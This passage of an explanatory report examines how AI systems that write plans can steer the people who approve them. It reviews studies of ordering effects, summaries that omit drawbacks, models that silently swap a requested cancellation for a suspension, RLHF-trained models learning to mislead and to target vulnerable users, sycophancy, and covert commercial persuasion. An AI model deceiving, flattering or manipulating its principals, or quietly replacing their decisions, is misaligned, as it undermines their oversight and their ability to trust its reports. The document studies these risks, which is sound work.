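A plan is mostly a list of commands, so this result is awkward for plan-only systems. The hospital's system could write "the department is busiest in the late afternoon, when it has too few nurses" instead of "move two nurses to the late afternoon", but the director asked for a plan and would still have to work out what to do. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that even systems that only provide evidence can be biased towards certain goals and values. For example, a system might report waiting times in detail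 but never mention tired nurses.

### What comes first

The first thing people read can anchor their judgment, so that they interpret later information in light of it or adjust their views too little in response. They may also stop reading before the end. Eye-tracking and click studies of search engines in the 2000s found that people favour results near the top of the page.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether it matters if people read an AI summary before or after its sources, in a preregistered experiment with 278 people. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, they read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated the product on a five-point scale after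 each step. The researchers rewrote the judgements in Amazon's AI summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each, covering the same features.

Reading a summary before the reviews moved people's attitudes towards the summary's verdict by an average of 0.89 points, compared with 0.39 points when they read it after the reviews. Some of this difference is expected, since someone who has already read four reviews has less to learn from a summary. But the reviews had about the same influence in either order, and only the reviews could overturn an opinion people had already formed.

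Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. In the study's regression, a negative summary that came first moved attitudes by about 1.5 points, and a positive one by only 0.3. This may be partly because participants had just read the seller's description, and someone who already likes a product can't move far up a five-point scale.

Depending on the condition, between 46% and 60% of ratings didn't change after the AI summary. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, contrary to Wang and colleagues' prediction.

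People also underestimated the summary's influence on them. It had more effect than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. A director who says "I mostly went by what the nurses told me" may be wrong, particularly if the AI's one-page summary was on top of the pile.

Evidence on the order of options is more mixed. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a product's position changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while short persuasive messages changed them by a significant 9.9 points. But when people and AI agents chose from 48 songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), the people favoured certain positions more strongly than the AI agents did. The length of the list may explain the difference, because comparing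 two products is easy and going through 48 songs is tedious. A plan with three alternatives is closer to the two-product case.

When an AI system chooses which options to show a person, the order in which it receives them can affect its choice. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that AI models recommended a hotel 2 to 4 percentage points less often when it was lower on the list than when it was first. Position had little effect on most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. In the shopping experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 90 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku penalised it by 35. If a hospital used a model like these to choose one of ten plans, the choice could depend on the order of the files.

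A recommended default is another way to put one option ahead of the rest. *Framing the Default*, an experiment without AI, asked 1,072 people to choose between a cheaper and a more expensive medication. Preselecting an option had no detectable effect, though the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate one. The wording of the question did matter, as about 75% ended up with the cheaper medication when asked which to choose, but only 58% did when asked which to reject. If the same pattern held for the hospital's form, the pre-ticked box would have mattered less than whether the form asked the director which plan to adopt or which to drop.

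### What a summary leaves out

A reader can check a claim in a plan by looking for evidence against it, but can't do this for a fact the plan leaves out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) makes this point about software that looks for errors in AI summaries. Most such software tests whether the sources support each statement. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes. Rewording their instructions or letting several of them vote didn't help much. Listing every fact from the consultation and looking for each one in the note worked better, although it failed when an omitted fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Jin and colleagues found a related problem in people, many of whom aren't sceptical enough about what a sender has chosen to withhold.

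Summaries can change the slant of a text without anyone intending it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews. They used another model to classify each text as positive, negative or neutral. The summary was classified differently from its source in 26% of cases, and gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the source in 10%. The models were mostly small or old, such as Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

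In one of the reviews, a customer calls a tablet fun and useful, complains about its storage, praises it as light and attractive, and ends by saying they returned it. The summary mentions the apps and the customisation but gives most of its space to the faults. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Every statement in the summary is in the review, so the difference comes from what the model kept.

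The researchers then tested whether such changes affect readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

This 32-point gap is large, but the researchers had chosen examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became a positive summary. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the four models turned a negative product review into a positive summary only about 1% to 2% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. The average summary therefore probably sways people much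 less than the 32-point gap suggests.

Text can be slanted without an extreme change or a false statement. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment by Tohidi and colleagues in which AI-written articles were equally accurate but emphasised different facts. The emphasis significantly shifted readers' emotional responses and their attitudes to policies.

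*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment on omission with 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia, where the average price was about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of reviews that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, others saw one that listed only the strengths, and a further group saw no summary. Each summary was labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human editor, or left unlabelled.

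Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses slightly increased requests for dealer appointments and had no detectable effect on purchases. With the AI label, leaving them out reduced appointment requests but increased purchases. The estimates imply about 12 purchases for every 10,000 times a user viewed a car if the summary gave only strengths, and about 5 if it also gave weaknesses. Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI has processed many reviews, so they take the weaknesses it reports to be widespread. This would make them more curious at first and more cautious when it is time to pay.

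There were only a few hundred purchases, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The experiment didn't measure whether buyers who saw only strengths later regretted their purchases. But it suggests that a drawback in an AI's summary can greatly affect an expensive decision, so a system aiming for approval would have a strong reason to leave it out.

Readers may feel well informed when the picture is one-sided. After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had all the information they needed. Participants said yes about 89% of the time when the AI summary and the reviews agreed, but only 81% of the time when they conflicted. Agreement between two sources is often a good reason for confidence, but here the researchers had decided whether the sources would agree, and participants had read only four reviews that were all positive or all negative. A director who gets a glowing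 plan and an equally glowing summary may likewise see no reason to ask about the night shift.

### A letter with a different decision

A system can also replace part of what a reader asked for without saying so. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026) tested whether people would notice this in a preregistered experiment with 360 US adults. The change affected content as well as wording, because participants received text containing a different decision from the one they had requested.

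Participants played an investor with $10,000 in a startup. They picked their three best reasons for supporting the company, worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to six potential investors, and sent the letter. Sixteen days later in the story, the startup's lead investor had withdrawn $6,000, and all 360 participants chose to withdraw completely. They signed a statement explaining why and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant's replies were scripted, and no language model was involved.

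For 60 participants, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as requested. Another 60 got a letter that suspended the investment instead. The whole letter appeared in the chat, but nothing marked it as different from the request. Participants could send it, hold it or ask for changes, but they couldn't edit it themselves. If they said the letter should announce their exit, the assistant corrected it. If they asked only for a different tone, it tightened the wording and kept the suspension.

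Of the 60 people who got the substituted letter, 45 sent it, seven got a cancellation letter and sent that instead, and eight sent nothing. In the group whose assistant had followed instructions, 53 of 60 sent the cancellation. Almost the same share of people sent a letter in both groups (87% and 88%), so a company that measured only whether users finished the task would not have noticed the substitution.

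Participants didn't seem to notice either. On a seven-point scale, those with the substituted letter rated the assistant 2.4 for trying to change their mind, and those whose assistant had complied rated it 2.6. The two groups' confidence in the decision did not differ detectably.

Of the 45 people who sent a suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. These 11, who made up 18% of the group, are the clearest failures. The other 34 said that they wanted to suspend the investment, and some may have read the letter and decided that suspending was a better idea, so it would be too strong to say that all 45 were tricked. Even in the group with the compliant assistant, 43% said at the end that they preferred to suspend, although they had signed a withdrawal statement and most had sent a cancellation. Wei Yang asked about intentions only after the letter had gone, so the experiment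 can't show who had noticed the change.

In other groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision, refused to carry it out immediately, or asked whether the participant wanted its opinion first. Open disagreement stopped many of these participants from acting. Between 47% and 61% sent a letter, and every letter carried out the original decision to cancel.

Real models sometimes make this kind of substitution. In a separate test, Wei Yang had six models talk with a simulated founder about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote the email as requested 9 times and withheld it 45 times. In the other 36, they wrote an email saying the listing was only paused or delayed. GPT-5.4 made this change in 13 of its 15 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11. The conversation was designed to produce a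 conflict, so these figures don't show how often models make such substitutions in ordinary use.

### Comparing the effects

| Study | What changed | Result | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | A command instead of a flag, from a biased AI | Clinicians' odds of calling the police multiplied by 2.82 instead of 0.87 | Invented emergencies |
| Wang and colleagues | AI summary before the reviews instead of after | Attitudes moved 0.89 points instead of 0.39 | Imagined purchases |
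| UC San Diego | An extremely slanted summary instead of the review | 84% would buy instead of 52% | Stated intentions |
| Choi and colleagues | Weaknesses left out of a summary labelled as AI | About 12 purchases per 10,000 views instead of 5 | Real purchases |
| Wei Yang | A different letter instead of the one requested | 12% sent the letter they had asked for instead of 88% | Simulated investment |

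The studies use different scales, so the table can't rank them exactly. Replacing the content had by far the largest effect on what people did. The order of products in a shop had the smallest effect on people, at 4 points. It seems reasonable to worry more about what a plan leaves out or changes than about the order of its alternatives.

Neither expertise nor distrust of AI gave readers much protection. Clinicians followed the biased commands somewhat less than non-experts did, but the difference was within the margin of error. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment said they preferred human reviews, but the summaries still influenced them. AI models were the readers most easily swayed by order. This is a problem for schemes like Drexler's, in which AI advisers help people judge the plans, because some advisers may be more sensitive to presentation than the people they advise.

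Only the car experiment involved choices with real consequences, and its results are a reason for caution about the others. With the AI label, leaving out weaknesses reduced the number of people who made an appointment but increased the number who bought a car, so measuring only interest would have given the wrong direction for the effect on purchases. Similarly, a director's willingness to discuss a plan may be a poor guide to whether the director will approve it.

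### A slant in the analysis

These experiments all begin with finished advice, but the way a person frames a request can also change how an AI system analyses the evidence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang (2026) gave four AI agents identical data under different labels and let them write code, choose their methods and draw conclusions. The study comprised 1,800 runs across medicine, elections and military forecasting.

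In the main medical task, the agents received 20,000 synthetic patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were the same each time, but the exposure's name was alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or X. The data contained a real harmful effect, which an analyst could find by adjusting for pre-exposure differences between patients. Adjusting for later events, such as follow-up visits, made the effect look smaller or disappear.

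Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was labeled alcohol, but not when it was labeled a vaccine. The labels also changed the models' methods. Claude Opus 4.8 based its final answer on the misleading adjustment in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs. After finding the correct result, it ran about four times as many commands in the vaccine runs as in the alcohol runs.

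Eddie Yang accepts that it isn't always a mistake for an analyst to rely on prior beliefs, such as a well-founded doubt that a vaccine causes throat cancer. To test whether the agents were also choosing methods for the answers they gave, he built a second set of records in which the exposure had no effect but the same adjustment made it look harmful. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 relied on the adjustment in 12% and 20% of the alcohol runs, respectively, and in none of the vaccine runs. In the first set of records, where the adjustment hid a real harm, they had favoured it for vaccines instead. A fixed belief about the right method would not easily explain this reversal, though Yang calls the evidence only suggestive.

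GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. In medicine and military forecasting, its yes-or-no conclusions hardly changed with the label, apparently because it often applied the same analytical rule whatever the result. But in the election task, it was more likely to find manipulation when the data were labeled as coming from Venezuela than from the United States.

Clearer instructions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. GLM-5.2 found harm in every alcohol run but only 12% of the vaccine runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified which measurements came after the exposure.

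Recommendations can also depend on who is speaking in the request. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of brain aneurysms that had not burst. When the description was in the third person, every model committed to a recommendation in every case. When the same facts came from a patient who was anxious about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 of the 67. All three models also recommended one type of surgery much less often when the patient was speaking.

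This kind of slant can affect a plan before the system starts writing it. Suppose the hospital's system predicts that moving two nurses will do no harm, and chooses a method that estimates the extra wait at night as five minutes instead of thirty. It could then report the five minutes on page one, in plain language and with every alternative listed. Giving half the committee a reworded version would not reveal the error, because both versions would contain the same wrong number.

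## Systems trained or instructed to win acceptance

A system can write slanted plans even if nobody asks it to persuade anyone. A developer who trains a plan-only system has to reward some plans over others. If the developer rewards plans that sound effective, even when their steps are unpleasant, the system will write plans that no hospital would carry out. If the developer instead rewards only plans that look good enough to carry out, this also rewards whatever makes a plan look good, including manipulating the reader. The same pressure arises when software writes many drafts and keeps the one most likely to win approval, and when companies compete for users.

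The developer could try to measure and penalise manipulation, for example by predicting whether reading a plan will make people more favourable to the system's later plans. But an honest account of the night shift could have that effect too, by earning the director's trust. The penalty would also miss a manipulative plan that wins approval for itself without changing how people view later ones.

### Training on approval

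Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to finish training a language model. People judge sample outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the judges tend to overlook a longer wait at night, the reward model's scores probably won't reflect it either.

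In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its errors more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Training increased approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% in one set-up and from 47% to 70% in another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

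The trained question-answering model invented statistics, quoted selectively and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that judges wrote. One of its programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests but every test its judge tried. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

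Later work undermined the question-answering result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. The language model saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

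Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original set-up had stayed near 50%. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without human judges, and did not retrain the programming model. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, which differs from paid annotators' judgements.

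The original set-up may not be a good model of ordinary RLHF, but it may be a fairly good model of how people judge plans. A hospital director can't look up how long patients will wait under a new rota, just as the reward model had no access to the passage. Training on such judgements does little to reward accurate predictions of the wait. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, but a hospital would have to carry out many plans to reward them this way.

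Other experiments found that training for approval encourages misleading text. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), such training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased vague wording, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If a planning system learned to do this with hospital directors, and 2 in 100 were vulnerable, a company could check the system's plans for the other 98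 hospitals and find nothing wrong.

### Keeping the most approved draft

Without training the model further, a developer can add a program that requests many drafts, predicts how much the reader will like each one, and shows only the one it rates highest. This also selects for quality if readers prefer better plans, but it may select for persuasive wording much faster.

Suppose the hospital's system writes drafts that differ in how much time they would really save and in how appealing their wording is. The real saving has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 5 minutes. The wording changes how much time the director thinks a draft would save, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The two are independent and follow bell curves. The program picks the draft with the highest apparent saving:

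apparent saving = real saving + effect of the wording

The winner's average advantage over a typical draft is then:

| Number of drafts | Apparent advantage | Real advantage | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 10 | 17.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| 100 | 28.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |

Each part contributes in proportion to its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. The variances are 25 and 100, so the wording accounts for four-fifths of the apparent advantage no matter how many drafts the system writes. The hospital still gets a better plan than it would by picking a draft at random, but the director's estimate becomes less accurate as the number of drafts grows.

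If a standard form reduced the wording's standard deviation to 2.5 minutes, the most approved of 10 drafts would save 6.9 extra minutes instead of 3.4, because the program would be choosing mainly on substance. Choosing by approval can also make the result worse if worse plans tend to have more appealing descriptions, perhaps because they leave out more. With the original figures and a correlation below −0.5 between a plan's quality and the appeal of its description, the most approved draft would on average be worse than one picked at random.

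Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of selection in part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models set up to persuade them. A reward model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

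With open-source Llama models, selection moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have varied less, leaving less to choose from.

### Competition and flattery

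A developer may select for approval without ever measuring it. In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler likens advice that wins users because it is appealing to news that goes viral whether or not it is true, and to food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy. For example, if hospitals renew contracts with the companies whose plans their directors like best, those companies will tend to survive.

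An AI can make itself likeable by praising a plan the director already favours. Researchers call this sycophancy, but they measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts and failing to question how users describe a situation.

Training on approval can encourage flattery, because people judging responses tend to prefer those that match a user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when these preferences change a model's behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its excessive flattery had made it unreliable.

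The models tested in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) endorsed users' actions 47% more than people did. In a set of cases where people had not endorsed what a user did, the models still endorsed it about half the time. In two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants, flattering responses made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict than non-flattering responses did. The effects were smaller in live conversations than when people read about hypothetical conflicts, and the effect on willingness to repair the conflict was about a third as large.

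*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared flattering advice with no advice and found more reassuring results. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They also made answers slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

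This surprised most of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI provided enough new information to outweigh its flattery. When they instructed it to flatter more, the benefit shrank, but people who got its advice still didn't end up detectably further towards their initial leanings than people who got no advice.

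These findings are compatible, because a flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. A director who asks a flattering system about a favourite plan may learn about the night shift after three paragraphs of praise, but would not learn about it from a system that left it out.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found little sign that competition is making flattery worse. Participants rated the more flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. In tests of 54 other models, newer ones weren't clearly more flattering than older ones. This is good evidence that competition isn't simply pushing systems towards more praise, but weaker evidence about omissions, since a user who never learns about a drawback can't rate the system lower for leaving it out.

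### Changing what people believe

Experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people give some idea of how strongly a system trained for acceptance could influence its readers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the average persuasive condition moved political opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Combining the most effective model, instructions and training would raise this to an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

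A written plan is more like a single message than a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points. A director who can ask the system follow-up questions may therefore be easier to persuade than one who only reads the plan, although questions can also expose the plan's weaknesses.

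A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. When a director approves a plan the day after reading it, a larger share of the plan's influence probably remains.

The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But it made some models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

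The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. Instructing a model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. A hospital that checked every claim in a plan would catch the false ones, but the plan could still be about as persuasive.

Tailoring arguments to the individual had surprisingly little effect. Giving the models information about a participant, such as their initial opinion, age or political party, added only about 0.4 points on average. A system that has read all of a director's emails might do better, but these results give no particular reason to expect a large gain.

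### Changing what people do

Accepting a plan is a decision, so changes in opinion are only indirect evidence of how well a system could win acceptance. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinion change and petition signing in experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant talked to an AI about one of eight real petitions or, in the control group, about a neutral topic. To sign a petition, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

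The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, an instruction to give information about the issue was among the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures (16.2 points). An instruction that let the model combine several strategies worked best for getting signatures (23.7 points).

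Opinions also changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. A system aiming for acceptance might therefore gain more by getting a sympathetic director to sign today than by persuading a sceptical one. Asking directors whether a plan had changed their minds would miss this kind of influence.

AI can also outperform professionals at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a UK fundraising firm to persuade people to give real money to charity. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave more on average.

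The clearest evidence on purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the study, 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose an ebook to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five AI models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so random choices would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

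| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the AI's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

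Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Active persuasion had a large effect even when the AI was hiding it, while order alone had little. Hiding the persuasion reduced the AI's influence by about 20 percentage points, so the possibility that a reader will notice persuasion offers some protection. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose sponsored books.

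Salvi and colleagues then let participants exchange their book for $1. About a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive AI. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. This may mean that the AI had given them real reasons to like it, or that the choice was too unimportant to reconsider.

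Results were more mixed for choices about money and health. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A control group read cards that argued for one side. The table shows how many people switched from the opposing side to the promoted one, and how many committed some of their own bonus money.

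| Topic | Switched sides, cards | Switched sides, AI | Committed money, cards | Committed money, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 10% | 10% |

The AI changed more minds than the cards on policy and finance, but it significantly increased financial commitments only in finance. On health, it did no better than the cards on either measure. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive there, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it less engaging. So a model's success in persuading investors is a poor guide to its success in persuading patients or hospital directors.

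In another condition, the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the policy conversations, the share of its responses containing such tactics rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the model was no more successful on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Counting manipulative phrases in a plan would therefore be of little use in predicting how likely the plan is to win approval.

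### Reasons to expect less from real plans

These trials probably overstate how easily an AI could steer a hospital. The participants were paid, so the AI had their attention, and signing a petition or picking a free book committed them to very little. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both studies that people may be hard to engage this much outside a paid survey. A hospital director also has colleagues and a budget to consider, and much more to lose. But a director who has asked for a plan will give it attention without being paid to.

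Readers may also become more sceptical. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) mentions research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a timely warning. The labels in the book experiment did not clearly help, so the timing and content of a warning may matter.

People can also easily overestimate how cunning a persuasive plan is likely to be. Convincing a director that a plan will shorten waits is easier than writing one that does. Writing a plan that convinces the director while secretly achieving something else is harder still. Training on approval directly rewards only convincing the director. A system that has learned only that would write plausible plans that don't work.

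The evidence from approval training fits this modest view better than the sinister one. The models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to make wrong answers look right, but not to use those answers to pursue a larger aim. In the persuasion trials, the researchers supplied the goals. This is reassuring only as long as systems' abilities are limited. A system that can write a working plan for its own purposes might also be able to present it as a plan for the hospital's, and nobody knows how much more ability that would take.

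## What a reader's approval can and cannot catch

A hospital director can refuse a plan without knowing what is wrong with it, perhaps because the budget is tight or the promised 76 minutes sounds too good. If nobody carries out the plan, the nurses stay where they are, even if the system that wrote it made a mistake or was steering the director. This is the main benefit of requiring a person's approval. But a director who refused every plan would get nothing from the system, so the benefit depends on refusing the right ones.

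Some bad plans contain errors, such as a forecast that leaves out patients who arrive at night. The director can look for these errors by comparing the plan with the hospital's records or asking a nurse. Other plans may be bad because the system chose them for a purpose the director doesn't share. That purpose is harder to detect, since every step can be sensible and every number correct.

How much an approval reveals about a plan depends on how often the reader approves good plans and how often the reader approves bad ones:

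odds that an approved plan is good = odds before review × (approval rate for good plans / approval rate for bad plans)

Suppose half of the system's plans are good. If the director approves 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, a good plan is three times as likely to be approved, and three in four approved plans are good. If the director approves 90% of both, only half of the approved plans are good, the same as before the review. A high approval rate doesn't show that a reader is careless, because the plans may be excellent. To find out whether readers are careless, researchers have to give them some plans that the researchers know are bad.

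### Time to decide and plans that are hard to check

In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler expects people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because these usually leave time to weigh the options. He points out that people can deliberate slowly even over a strategy that involves very fast action. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy includes swift counterstrikes. He adds that adopting a long-term strategy need not mean a long-term commitment, since people can revise it as circumstances or their preferences change.

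The nuclear example also shows how much a single approval can cover. A director might accept a plan that automatically calls in extra staff whenever 40 patients are waiting. Accepting the plan approves every future call-in, including one during a snowstorm when the roads are dangerous. The director had weeks to think about the rule, but nobody reviews the individual call-ins.

Drexler also considers decisions that can't wait. If the AI's suggestions are all likely to be very good, someone in a hurry could glance through them and pick one by instinct. The person is still formally in charge, but the safety of the choice depends almost entirely on what the AI suggested. It hardly matters which option the person picks if they are all good, and a quick scan probably won't reveal that one of them is a trap.

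*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which argued that few of the possible plans for curing cancer would respect human values, is much less optimistic about inspection. Its writer, Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth in which they consider whether people could read an oracle's plans and discard the unfriendly ones. Raemon doubts that people could tell which plans were unfriendly, and adds that they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth agrees, and thinks many people wrongly expect about half of 100 plans to be reasonable.

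Suppose only one plan in 1,000 is good, and a careful reader approves 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones. The reader will approve about one plan in 92, and only about one in 12 of the approved plans will be good, because bad plans are so much more common. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, though, and a trained system doesn't draw its plans at random from everything possible. If half of its plans were good, about 99% of those the same reader approved would be good.

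A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that the argument has the same form for curing cancer as for beating a grandmaster at chess, where it clearly fails. Another suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The difficulty of checking seems to depend on the task in a similar way. A mathematical proof can be extremely hard to find but much easier to verify, because each line has to follow from earlier ones. A reader can't check the forecasts in the hospital plan line by line like this.

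The discussion of chess also produced an example of a hidden purpose. A complete plan for a game would need a reply to every possible move, so a commenter supposed that an oracle would give only the next step and tell the user to come back for more. The oracle's first advice is to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes from the question that his opponent knows about an affair, so he loses as gracefully as he can. A reader who checked this plan for errors would find none, because the harm depends on the affair, which the plan doesn't mention.

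The reader might still refuse the step, because a question about Madrid has no obvious purpose in a chess plan. A rule against steps whose purpose the plan doesn't explain would catch some cases like this, but not all, since the oracle could explain that small talk relaxes people.

Approval also comes too late for anything the system does while writing the plan. If it takes over other computers to get more processing power, for example, rejecting the finished plan won't undo the intrusion.

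### Trusting flawed plans

Researchers have begun to test how well people review plans written by AI. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to use an assistant that wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. Three of the six plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

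The table shows results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor intervene while the assistant carried them out. The trust figures are derived from the study's measure of how often people's trust matched the quality of the plan.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Assistant succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
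| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
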